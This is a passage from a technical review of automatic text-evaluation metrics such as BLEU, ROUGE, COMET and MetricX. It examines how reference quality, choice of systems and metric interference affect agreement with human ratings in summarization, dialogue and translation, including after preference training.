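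This is the most direct evidence that poor references caused the failure, but it covers one metric, one criterion and 50 articles, and Zhang and colleagues plot the result without giving a coefficient. The new references differed from the old ones in more than faithfulness. The freelancers wrote about 50 words, whereas the XSUM references are usually one sentence, and each article had three summaries instead of one. Pegasus and BRIO also lost the advantage they had from imitating the old references. Any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement.

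In a blind comparison, annotators overall liked the better references, which freelancers wrote, as much as the summaries from the best model, Instruct Davinci. The model copied longer stretches of text from the article, averaging 12.1 words compared with 2.1 for the freelancers, so word overlap between their summaries would be limited even when both were good.

### When several good references disagree

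A single reference can produce a misleading ranking even when nothing is wrong with the reference. *References Matter* (2025) tests this on datasets with several human summaries of each text. The researchers repeatedly drew one summary per text, ranked the systems against it, and measured how well the rankings agreed. For BLEU and ROUGE, agreement was very weak to moderate, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. METEOR was much more stable. On SummEval, a set of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles with eleven references each, ROUGE needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. By contrast, every metric produced stable rankings on DUC2004, whose references are at most 75 characters long.

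If a metric ranks systems differently when given two equally good sets of references, at least one of those rankings must differ from the human one, so instability limits how well the metric can agree with people. On SummEval, the ROUGE-1 scores of human summaries of the same article, each measured against the others, span about 35 points on average, while the scores of all the systems' summaries span less than 20. Even so, 79 percent of the recent summarization papers in one survey use ROUGE.

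They also compared the metrics with human ratings of individual summaries in two datasets. SummEval has expert ratings of 16 systems built between 2017 and 2019. For GUMSum, a set of 48 documents in 12 genres, three students rated summaries written by people and by four newer language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Correlations were weak on SummEval and weaker on GUMSum. Adding references raised the correlations on SummEval but left them unchanged or slightly lower on GUMSum.

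The four newer models were close in quality, with average relevance ratings between 4.07 and 4.26, compared with 4.22 for the human writers, which leaves little difference for a metric to detect. But the two datasets also differ in genre, raters and reference style, so the lower correlation can't be attributed to better outputs alone. Four systems were also too few for a system-level correlation.

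### Conversation and open questions

Overlap metrics have the most trouble where many different answers are acceptable. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give the example of a conversation where one speaker suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply declines and asks for something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are reasonable, but the model's gets a BLEU score of 0.

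Liu and colleagues tested the metrics on casual conversations from Twitter and technical help from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus. They took 20 conversations from each source and gave each one five possible replies: a random one, one from each of three systems, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers rated the replies from 1 to 5, and Liu and colleagues kept the ratings from 23 of them. The table shows Spearman correlations over the 100 replies from each source.

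| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 (runs of up to two words) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 (the usual version) | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| One half of the volunteers against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On Ubuntu, none of the metrics' correlations with human judgement is distinguishable from zero. Poor agreement among the raters can't explain this, since the two halves of the group gave nearly identical rankings. A narrow range of quality can't explain it either, because Liu and colleagues chose replies that covered the scale almost evenly. The sample included both random and human replies, which should have made the metrics' task easy.

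The Twitter result for BLEU-4 is less impressive than it looks, because almost no reply shared a four-word run with its reference. Nearly all the scores came from smoothing, a small correction that stops them from being exactly zero. BLEU-1 averaged 0.10 when a reply and its reference differed in length by more than about six words, and 0.17 otherwise, although people rated the two groups of replies about equally. The systems are a decade old, but scoring against a reference is still a problem when many answers are valid.

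In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) used current data with far more references. They gave 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit to five open models with seven to ten billion parameters, and compared each answer with every direct reply to the question, a median of 14. As a baseline, they scored answers against replies to a different question. BLEU-1 averaged 16.6 for these mismatched pairs and between 21.1 and 22.6 for the five models. The scores therefore separated matched from mismatched pairs, but the models were only 1.5 points apart.

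ROUGE-L separated the models more, with scores from 16.7 to 21.8, but largely ranked them from shortest answers to longest. The two models with the shortest answers, averaging 12 and 15 words, scored highest, and the two with the longest, at about 32 words, scored lowest. Krishnappa and colleagues found the same pattern in BERTScore's precision. Correcting for length shrank the largest gap between two models from 0.63 standard deviations to 0.09.

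*RECOM* has no human quality ratings, so it can't show whether the metrics missed real differences. The models it compared may have been about equally good, and three language models acting as judges also found little difference between them. But its baseline is a useful warning that a metric can pass an easy test, such as telling relevant answers from irrelevant ones, without helping to choose between two decent models.

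### BLEU's standing in translation

Translation has the longest record, because WMT has tested metrics against human ratings every year since 2008. The 2024 and 2025 rounds did not include ROUGE or METEOR, so the recent evidence concerns BLEU. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) ranked BLEU 23rd of 26 metrics. Metrics trained on human ratings did best, as they had in 2023. In the 2025 round, BLEU scored higher than COMET-22 at the system level, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025).

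Both rounds measure system-level agreement with soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, this measure calculates the confidence that the first is better, once from the human scores and once from the metric's scores. The accuracy for that pair is 1 minus the difference between the two confidences. A metric that ordered systems at random would average about 0.5 or slightly more.

| Metric | 2024 English–German | 2024 English–Spanish | 2024 Japanese–Chinese | 2025, 14 pairs | 2025, without metric-tuned systems |
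|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| chrF | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| COMET-22 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge, no reference | – | – | – | 0.85 | 0.84 |

For English–Spanish in 2024, BLEU did no better than chance and scored below a control metric computed from the reference alone, which can't distinguish one system from another. The Spanish reference was mediocre, and the systems were unusually close in quality. Excluding one very weak entry, they averaged between 0.12 and 1.52 error points per segment, compared with 1.58 to 5.07 for German and 1.22 to 6.60 for Japanese–Chinese. Either the reference or the closeness of the systems could explain BLEU's failure, and three language pairs are too few to tell which.

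BLEU's recovery in 2025 has at least two likely causes. Some translation systems that year used automatic metrics in training, which inflates their scores on those metrics and similar ones. When Lavie and colleagues dropped the systems likely to have done this, COMET-22 rose to BLEU's level. They also note that the test covered more languages and a wider range of translation quality than before, including output in the wrong language or script. They still call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis.

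BLEU's 2025 score is not high in absolute terms. Its ordinary pairwise accuracy, which measures only whether each pair is in the right order, was 0.767, so it misordered about 23 of every 100 pairs.

The 2025 round also tested how poor references affect metrics. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which the human reference ranked first with three (English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German) in which it ranked well down the list. BLEU and chrF each scored 0.15 lower on the pairs with poor references, and COMET-22 scored 0.04 lower. The two groups also differ in other ways. The first includes languages such as Icelandic and Estonian, in which systems vary widely, and that alone would help any metric. But GPT-4.1, which used no references, scored only 0.03 lower on the second group, so that group was probably not much harder to rank, and most of BLEU's drop seems to come from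 the references.

WMT (2026) included an evaluation task again. Because that year's data mostly lacks ordinary human references, its results can't simply extend this series.

### Why the choice of systems matters

A metric's correlation with people describes the sample of systems as much as the metric. In a simple model, a system's score is its true quality q plus an error e that has nothing to do with quality. If quality has a standard deviation of σ_q across the systems and the error one of σ_e, the Pearson correlation between score and quality is:

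$$r = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

The same metric can look excellent or nearly useless even with the error fixed at 3 points. The last column assumes normally distributed errors.

| Spread of quality, σ_q | Correlation | Chance of ordering two systems correctly when they are σ_q apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 99% |
| 3 | 0.71 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 59% |

Zhang and colleagues' data can illustrate the effect. ROUGE-L's τ of 0.72 for relevance on CNN/DailyMail covers 18 systems. Three of these were versions of GPT-3 with no instruction training and no examples in the prompt. People rated their relevance at 1.84, 1.93 and 3.50, and rated every other system at least 3.85. The three appear in 48 of the 153 pairs of systems. If ROUGE-L ordered all 48 correctly, as seems likely, its τ for the remaining 15 systems was only about 0.59.

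For the same reason, WMT's organizers left the weak entry out of their calculations in 2024. Keeping such a system adds one easy pair for every other system in the sample, which raises the metric's reported accuracy without any change in the metric.

### Comparing a model before and after preference training

A model and its preference-trained version are usually close in quality, which puts the comparison near the bottom row of the table. A larger test set averages out random variation between test items, but it doesn't reduce error that comes from traits of the system itself, such as how much its normal wording resembles the references.

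ROUGE-L made this kind of error on CNN/DailyMail. It scored Pegasus and BRIO above the general language models, although people rated Instruct Davinci higher for relevance (4.60) than the two summarizers (4.38 and 4.40). Pegasus and BRIO had learned to write like the references, and a model that has been fine-tuned but not yet preference-trained may have done the same.

Reference-based scores may still be useful for comparing two versions of one model, because the versions share most of their habits and much of the system-specific error should cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Zhang and colleagues' results support this. They found that ROUGE-L agreed better with human judgement within a group of similar models than across groups, and that among the general language models a gap of more than 0.05 usually meant a real improvement. How much of the error cancels in a before-and-after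 comparison depends on how much the training changes the model's style. DPO barely moved BLEU in the two ALMA experiments, so the versions may have stayed similar enough for the errors to cancel. CPO changed the wording far more, so the errors can't be assumed to cancel in that case.

Published thresholds for a "meaningful" difference have the same weakness. Lavie and colleagues estimate that a gap of 3.0 BLEU points gives 80 percent confidence that human raters would find a significant difference in the same direction. The 2024 estimates for individual language pairs were 1.4 for Japanese–Chinese, 5.4 for English–German and 11 for English–Spanish, so no single threshold is reliable across language pairs. All these estimates come from comparing pairs of competition entries, most of which have little in common. CPO lowered BLEU by more than 3.0 points in translation out of English, yet scores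 on the learned metrics rose.

None of these correlation studies reports the most relevant figure, which is how often a metric ranks a model and its own preference-trained version in the same order as human raters, over many such pairs. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's Reddit experiment, where ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell to chance when both summaries came from the feedback-trained model.

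## Do better references repair the metrics?

Better references can stop BLEU or ROUGE from scoring the worse of two systems higher, but they do much less to help a word-overlap metric rank two good outputs. Researchers have tried rewriting the references, paying for better ones, collecting several for each input, and having strong language models write them.

### Rewriting references to remove translationese

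Human translations tend to keep traces of the source language, such as its word order, and are often simpler than text written directly in the target language. Linguists call this style translationese. Freitag and colleagues argue that scoring against such references overrates systems that translate phrase by phrase and underrates those whose output is more natural.

To test this, they had linguists paraphrase the official references for the 22 English–German systems of 2019. In a trial on 100 sentences, the linguists changed little and the scores hardly moved. The team then told them to change as much as possible, including the sentence structure, while keeping the meaning. Other linguists translated the test set again, and linguists paraphrased that new translation too. Raters scored each version from 0 to 100 for adequacy, meaning how fully it expresses the source.

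| References | Adequacy | System-level τ of BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Official translation | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| New translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the official translation | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the new translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Best-rated of the four for each sentence | 95.3 | 0.79 |

The paraphrases had the lowest ratings, but BLEU was more accurate with them than with the translations they came from. Choosing the best-rated version of every sentence raised adequacy by more than 13 points over the paraphrased official references but did not improve τ. A better-rated reference is therefore not always more useful. Freitag and colleagues suspect the ratings are partly unfair because a restructured sentence is harder to check against its source.

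A rise in τ from 0.72 to 0.79 means BLEU misorders about 24 of the 231 system pairs instead of 32. The change is clearer among the seven best systems. People ranked Facebook's system first. BLEU ranked it sixth of the seven with the official references and first with the paraphrases.

The matching words explain why. With ordinary references, the four-token sequence that Facebook's system matched most often (28 times) was the German for "he said" with its punctuation. With the paraphrases, it most often matched names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake". Such matches are rarer, so the top systems' BLEU scores fell from about 45 to about 15.

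Another of their experiments closely resembles the preference-training problem. It compares a system trained only on existing translations with two that also learned from natural German text. One adds automatic post-editing, a second model that rewrites the output to sound more natural. The other uses back-translation, which creates extra training pairs by machine-translating German text into English.

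| | Translations only | With post-editing | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, official references | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

Post-editing improved the human rating but lowered BLEU by 4.8 points, almost exactly as much as CPO did in translation out of English. The paraphrased references ranked all three systems correctly, but the gains were only 0.2 and 0.4 points and were not tested for significance, so a developer could easily read them as no change. Also, none of the three systems was preference-trained.

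Language models can paraphrase more cheaply than linguists, but they need careful instructions too. In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023), a plain request for ten paraphrases of each reference mostly produced single-word substitutions and kept the sentence structure. Such paraphrases would give a metric more synonyms to match without removing translationese.

### Paying for quality and quantity

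Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, compared four grades of human translation from English to Czech. Two came from ordinary translation vendors, one from a high-quality vendor and one from translation scholars. They averaged segment-level τ with human judgements across six metrics (BLEU, chrF, TER, two versions of COMET and BLEURT), using only pairs of translations whose human scores differed by more than 25 points.

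| References | BLEU | COMET-22 | Average of six metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vendor, weakest | 0.082 | 0.189 | 0.129 |
| Ordinary vendor, second | 0.103 | 0.195 | 0.141 |
| High-quality vendor | 0.109 | 0.191 | 0.154 |
| Translation scholars | 0.103 | 0.192 | 0.147 |
| All four, scores averaged | 0.134 | 0.199 | 0.166 |

The worst references gave the worst results, but the most expert ones, written by scholars, did not give the best. The scholars had often restructured sentences to suit Czech, which uses word order to separate new information from what the reader already knows. The systems mostly kept the English order, so their output matched these references less.

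This result need not contradict the German experiment, where restructured references helped, because the two studies measure different things. A freely worded reference matches fewer words, which makes the score of any single sentence noisier. Much of that noise averages out over the 1,997 sentences of the German test, and the references still avoid the bias towards translationese. Zouhar and Bojar expect the scholars' references to become more useful as machine translations become more fluent.

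The effect of quality is small in absolute terms. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.129 means the metric ranks the better translation higher in 56.5 percent of pairs, and 0.154 means 57.7 percent. Something other than poor quality may also explain the weakest set's result, because that set is largely corrected output from one of the competing systems.

These numbers make the conflict with earlier research look smaller, since a change of about one pair in a hundred could count as either an effect or the lack of one. Hamon and Mostefa found in 2008 that reference quality had little influence in some settings, and Zouhar and Bojar attribute the difference to today's much better systems. That explanation fits the quality line, but it fits less well with a similar finding by Mathur and colleagues in 2020, when neural systems were already strong.

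Correcting existing references is cheaper than commissioning new ones. When professionals revised the weakest set, its average τ rose from 0.129 to 0.154, matching the best original set. Their revisions of the two better sets added 0.004 or less. Laypeople's revisions added 0.011 to both, but the difference may be chance in such a small dataset. Revision also lowered the systems' raw scores. Against the high-quality vendor's references, average BLEU fell from 37.1 to 31.0, although the translations had not changed. A team that corrects its references between two tests could wrongly conclude that its model got worse.

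Extra references helped every metric when Zouhar and Bojar scored each output against each reference and averaged the scores. Most of the benefit came from the first seven references. Freitag and colleagues saw no such benefit from BLEU's built-in method, which lets an output match any of the references. Using all four sets of references gave a τ of 0.75, compared with 0.79 for one paraphrased set. The words that matched a paraphrase were mostly a subset of those that matched an ordinary translation, so adding the paraphrases barely changed the scores.

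The level of measurement probably matters too. Bojar and others reported in 2013 that a test of 3,000 sentences with one reference each could be about as reliable as a test of 100 to 200 sentences with six or seven references each. Adding references or sentences reduces noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the references share.

A few extra references also can't cover everything a good translator might write. Zouhar and Bojar scored one Czech machine translation of "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best" against each of 13 good human translations. Its BLEU score ranged from 10 to 100, depending on the reference. The reference that gave the score of 10 means roughly that three Scottish students now also belong to Europe's elite.

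### Letting strong models write the references

A language model can write thousands of references quickly, and its answers may be better than those in an old dataset. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this on 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. They had other language models write references and counted how often BLEU gave the higher score to the answer that the user had chosen, leaving out ties.

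| Method of choosing | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Longer answer wins | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

BLEU came within a few points of two strong reward models on a task where many answers are valid. The paper's introduction gives 75.6 percent for the larger reward model. The choice of writer mattered more than the number of references. A single reference by a very small model did worse than picking the longer answer, while one by Claude already exceeded 72 percent, so using five references added at most about two points.

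Agreement also depended strongly on length, falling as the mismatch between reference and answer lengths grew. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. When references are very long, most of their text matches neither answer.

The test favoured BLEU in one respect, because similarity to the reference works best when the reference is better than both answers. That was true of most pairs here, since the answers came from a dataset published in 2023 and the references from much stronger models of 2024 and 2025. The result therefore does not show that BLEU could compare two answers as good as Claude's.

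Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in training. For each of 5,000 requests, the model wrote eight answers, and reinforcement learning made those with above-average BLEU scores more likely. They compared this with using the 8-billion-parameter reward model instead of BLEU, and with fine-tuning on the references. The references came from an existing collection in which people had written a little under half of the answers. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

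| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the below | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU as reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEU was a usable reward, and a control run with random rewards produced little or no gain. But fine-tuning directly on the references for the same number of steps beat BLEU training on both Qwen models and matched it on Llama. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the references.

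Two members of the team also compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B and the version trained on the reward model, without knowing which model wrote which answer. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5 percent of pairs and the other in 52.5 percent, but these figures count ties in that model's favour.

The source of the references made a large difference in shorter runs on 1,000 requests. The partly human-written collection gave the best result, 45.3, and references by Claude gave 42.4. References by Gemini gave 34.6, almost no improvement on the untrained model. Length is again a likely cause. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens and training cut answers off at 512, so the brevity penalty would have lowered many scores regardless of what the answers contained.

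News summaries allow a more direct comparison of old and new references. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the original references with two-sentence summaries written by the large models Qwen1.5-72B and Llama2-70B. They then recomputed system-level τ on SummEval and on the human ratings that Zhang and colleagues had collected.

| Metric and references | Relevance, CNN/DailyMail | Relevance, XSUM | Relevance, SummEval | Coherence, XSUM |
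|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, original | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| ROUGE-L, by Qwen | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-L, by Llama | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore, original | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| BERTScore, by Qwen | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| BERTScore, by Llama | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

Agreement on relevance rose in every case, most of all on XSUM. Like the earlier replacement of XSUM references with freelancers' summaries, this is strong evidence that the original references were at fault. But agreement on coherence, the one strength of the original XSUM references, fell on that dataset. The new references changed which quality the metric measured best, and a developer interested only in coherence would have been better off with the old ones.

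### The advantage of the model that wrote the references

The main objection to model-written references is that they may favour the model that wrote them and others like it. WMT's 2026 data contains an example. *In the Blind* built its substitute references by having seven models translate each document and selecting one translation with reference-free metrics. GPT-5.5 supplied 23 percent of the selected references and scored highest of all systems on chrF against the full set, although human raters placed it eighth.

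This error was not visible in the high system-level correlation described earlier, which was calculated on the segments that also had a human translation. Across all sixteen language pairs, τ was lower (0.63), though raters had scored different systems on different documents.

Selection can also introduce new faults. An early version of the method chose text in the wrong language for about 145 of 3,277 documents, often fluent Russian in place of Kazakh or Belarusian. The team added a language check to remove these texts.

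In *Khmer PFGen-Bench*, Loem, Imajo and colleagues (2026) tested the writer's advantage with far more references. Their benchmark has 50 questions in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, with an average of 365 references per question from nine families of models. An n-gram in an answer earns credit according to the share of references that contain it, and a separate part of the score checks for required keywords. A model's own references raised its score, so the benchmark leaves them out when scoring that model but keeps references from closely related models.

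Loem and colleagues' model rankings barely changed with the choice of references, with a ρ of at least 0.95 between reference sets. As with GPT-5.5, a correlation over many models can hide an advantage for one of them. The advantage also does not always extend to related models. In the news study, two small Llama 3.2 models gained only about 0.2 points of BERTScore when the references came from Llama 2 instead of Qwen, about as much as the unrelated GPT-Neo-1.3B gained.

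For preference training, the source of the training answers may matter more than the model's family. If GPT-4 writes many of the preferred answers and also the test references, the trained model can increase its overlap with the references by picking up GPT-4's habits. References that resemble the preferred answers would then raise the score whether or not quality improved, which is the reverse of the original problem. Human references can introduce a similar bias, as the Czech set made from one competitor's output shows.

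Having several families of models write the references reduces the advantage of any one family and widens the range of wording. This matters more for models with instruction or preference training, because their answers tend to be less varied. For Khmer, Loem and colleagues compared references written by versions of Gemma-4-31B with and without this training against answers from other models. The trained version's references covered 48 percent of the three-unit sequences in those answers, and the untrained version's covered 58 percent. But more of the trained version's references were valid, 52 percent against 40 percent in a small manual check. That still left about half of them unusable, even after automatic filtering.

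References from a stronger writer also raise the limit on the quality the metrics can measure, but don't remove it. Once models surpass the new references, the metrics again show the reversals that the quality line predicts. Developers of small models can always use references from a larger model, but developers of the strongest models would have to pay experts to improve on their models' answers.

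### How much of the fault lies in word overlap

In some of these experiments, changing the metric raised τ more than improving the references did. With the weakest Czech references, BLEU had a τ of 0.082. Switching to the best references raised it by 0.027, while keeping the weakest references and switching to COMET-22 raised it by 0.107, about four times as much. COMET-22's results also varied little across the four reference sets.

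On XSUM, by contrast, changing the references helped more than changing the metric. New references written by Qwen raised ROUGE-L's τ for relevance by 0.44, while replacing ROUGE-L with BERTScore and keeping the old references lowered it slightly. On SummEval, better references alone raised ROUGE-L's τ from 0.37 to 0.45, and switching to BERTScore alone also gave 0.45, but the two changes together gave 0.81. Poor references had obscured most of the advantage of learned representations over counting words.

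Better references don't remove the limits of word overlap. In *References Matter*, human summaries of SummEval articles had an average ROUGE-L of only 28.5 out of 100 when scored against other people's summaries of the same article. A model could write as well as these people and still share little of their wording. Hundreds of references don't solve the problem either. In the Khmer benchmark, the scores ranked models much as a native speaker's ratings did (ρ = 0.94), but when two strong models answered the same question, the scores picked the better answer little more often than chance. Part of that failure may come from the ratings, because one person's ratings of similar answers are uncertain.

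References as poor as XSUM's are therefore the first thing to replace, since even a better metric fails with them. With ordinary professional translations, most of the problem comes from counting shared words. The CPO results also suggest this, because COMET-22 and BLEURT rose while BLEU fell on the same references. Paraphrased references might have turned BLEU's fall into a rise, as they did for automatic post-editing, but the rise would probably have been too small to measure the improvement.

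## How far can metrics that use no reference be trusted?

Poor references don't affect metrics that use no reference, and the best of these metrics for translation match human ratings almost as closely as their reference-based versions do. But their scores come from networks trained on past ratings, and those networks make systematic mistakes. Preference training can reinforce these mistakes along with real quality, especially when the same metric is used both to select the training pairs and to evaluate the model. A higher score is then weak evidence of improvement unless human ratings support it.

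### From human ratings to a metric

A reference-free metric for translation usually starts as a pretrained language network, to which developers add an output that produces a single number. They give the network the source text x and the translation y, and adjust its weights φ until the number M comes close to the rating h that people gave the same translation. A common measure of the remaining error is the squared difference, summed over all rated translations:

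$$\min_{\phi} \sum_i \big(M_\phi(x_i, y_i) - h_i\big)^2$$

A reference-based metric also takes the reference as input, but it can otherwise be the same as a reference-free one. According to Lavie and colleagues, COMET-22 and CometKiwi were trained on the same data, which includes ratings from the WMT competitions of 2017 to 2019. Both come from the translation company Unbabel. XCOMET, from the same family, works with or without a reference and also marks the words it treats as errors. CPO's training pairs were chosen using two metrics, KIWI-XXL (a larger version of CometKiwi) and XCOMET without a reference.

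Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe a newer metric, Google's MetricX-25, in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*. They built it from Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. They first trained it on ratings from 0 to 100, mostly by non-experts, and then on a mixture of such ratings and MQM scores from professional translators. A label in the input indicates which kind of score to predict. They also added artificial bad translations, such as fluent text unrelated to the source, because real competition data contains too few bad ones. Some training examples included a reference and others did not, so the same network can score a translation with or without one.

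The annotators who produced the MQM scores worked from the source, without a reference. A reference-free metric therefore uses the same texts as the annotators whose scores it is trained to predict.

### Accuracy with and without a reference

The 2025 WMT evaluation task allows a direct comparison over 14 language pairs. The table's system-level figures are soft pairwise accuracy, where guessing scores about 0.5. Segment-level accuracy is how often the metric and the human rating agree on which of two translations of the same passage is better, or that the two are equally good. The last two rows are controls that the organizers included to catch tests that are too easy.

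| Metric | System level | System level, without metric-tuned systems | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF, with reference | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22, with reference | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi, no reference | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25, no reference | 0.681 | 0.747 | 0.524 |
| Control that reads only the output | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.494 |
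| Control that reads only the source | 0.509 | 0.495 | 0.193 |

MetricX-25 loses 0.046 at the system level without a reference. The loss shrinks to 0.002 when Lavie and colleagues exclude systems that had probably used automatic metrics in training. The reference seems to have helped mainly by limiting the scores of translations tuned to learned metrics. A preference-trained model's outputs could also score too high for this reason.

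CometKiwi did much worse. It scored below the control given only the output and barely above the control given only the source, which cannot distinguish one system from another. This may be partly because the 2025 test used long passages in many languages, whereas CometKiwi was trained mostly on older ratings. Still, a developer who used it on similar material would have learned little about whether the translations were correct.

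Juraska and colleagues ran a single MetricX-25 network on the 2024 data with and without the reference. Without it, segment-level accuracy fell from 55.5 to 54.8 percent for English–German and from 57.7 to 56.7 percent for Japanese–Chinese. For English–Spanish, it rose from 69.1 to 69.3 percent, and system-level accuracy rose too. The Spanish reference had ranked only eighth of 15 entries, so it could add little information. These differences are small, and the team trained each version only once.

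### Strong translations are harder to rank

XCOMET was not part of the 2025 task, but *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) had already tested it on the kind of comparison that matters after preference training. The study collected translations of 200 passages per language pair from five strong systems, and one professional linguist per pair rated all five translations of each passage from 0 to 100. The table gives segment-level τ and the share of passages on which the metric's highest-scored translation was one of the linguist's top-rated translations. The last two rows are calculated from the published counts of top ratings.

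| Method | τ, English–German | τ, Chinese–English | Top choice correct, English–German | Top choice correct, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XXL, no reference | 0.252 | 0.340 | 44.4% | 44.0% |
| KIWI-XXL, no reference | 0.198 | 0.279 | 43.9% | 46.6% |
| Average of these two, as in CPO | 0.223 | 0.304 | 45.5% | 46.6% |
| COMET, with reference | 0.234 | 0.169 | 50.5% | 47.1% |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | about 26% | about 40% |
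| Always Google Translate | – | – | about 31% | about 57% |

The reference-based metric did about as well as the others on English–German but much worse on Chinese–English, at least by τ. Reference quality may explain the difference. These passages come from the 2023 WMT data, where annotators ranked the German reference first of 13 entries and the English reference for Chinese 12th of 16. The linguist also found problems in up to a quarter of the Chinese source sentences, which could affect any metric.

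None of the metrics was accurate in absolute terms. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.223 means that the pair of metrics behind CPO ordered about 61 percent of translation pairs correctly, and 0.304 means about 65 percent. For Chinese–English, always choosing Google's translation would have picked a top-rated one more often than any metric did. CPO only has to choose the best and worst of three candidates, which is easier than ordering every pair, but many of its preference labels were probably still wrong.

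### Scoring a summary against its source

A metric can score a summary without a reference or a trained network by comparing the summary with the article. Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024) propose such a metric in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*. It gives each n-gram in the article a weight, which is high if the n-gram is frequent there but rare in other documents. A summary's score is based on the weights of the n-grams it contains, and a length penalty prevents a copy of the whole article from scoring well.

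They then damaged the references in SummEval by replacing some with three random sentences from the article. ROUGE's system-level agreement with human ratings of relevance fell as they replaced more references. The new metric was unaffected because it doesn't use references, and combining it with ROUGE gave a score that was less sensitive to the damage than ROUGE alone.

This is an easy safeguard when a dataset's references are as poor as XSUM's. But it only measures whether a summary mentions the important things, so a false sentence about the right people and places can still score well.

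### When one metric selects and grades

The two metrics that chose CPO's pairs also provided much of the evidence that CPO worked. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference, which occurs when a metric influences a model's outputs and the same metric, or a related one, then scores them. The influence is direct when the metric picks among finished translations and indirect when it shapes the training data, as it does in preference training.

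The simple model of a score as true quality plus error shows why a second metric may not solve the problem. Suppose one metric picks the highest-scoring of several translations. Some of the winner's advantage is real quality and some is a lucky error. Let w be the real share, which depends on how much quality and error vary, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of this metric and those of a second, equally accurate one. If both are normally distributed, the second metric records this share of the first one's gain:

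$$\text{share of the gain on the second metric} = w + \rho\,(1 - w)$$

If w is 0.5, a 10-point gain on the first metric includes 5 points of real quality. A second metric whose errors are unrelated to the first's would rise by 5 points, which is the correct amount. If their errors had a correlation ρ of 0.6, it would rise by 8. Learned translation metrics have similar training data and architectures, so ρ is unlikely to be zero.

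Pombal and colleagues tested direct interference with a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. Their model, Tower-v2 with seven billion parameters, wrote 20 translations of each sentence, and a metric chose the one that agreed best with the other 19. They compared the chosen translations with the model's ordinary output. For English to Chinese, the results were:

| Output | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi | XCOMET, no reference |
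|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 84.31 |
| Chosen with COMET-22 | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 85.58 |
| Chosen with BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 85.41 |

BLEU fell by more than four points while most learned metrics rose, as also happened with CPO. This pattern alone cannot show whether the translations improved or only moved towards what the metrics score highly. Both may have happened, since earlier studies with human raters found that this kind of selection improves translations.

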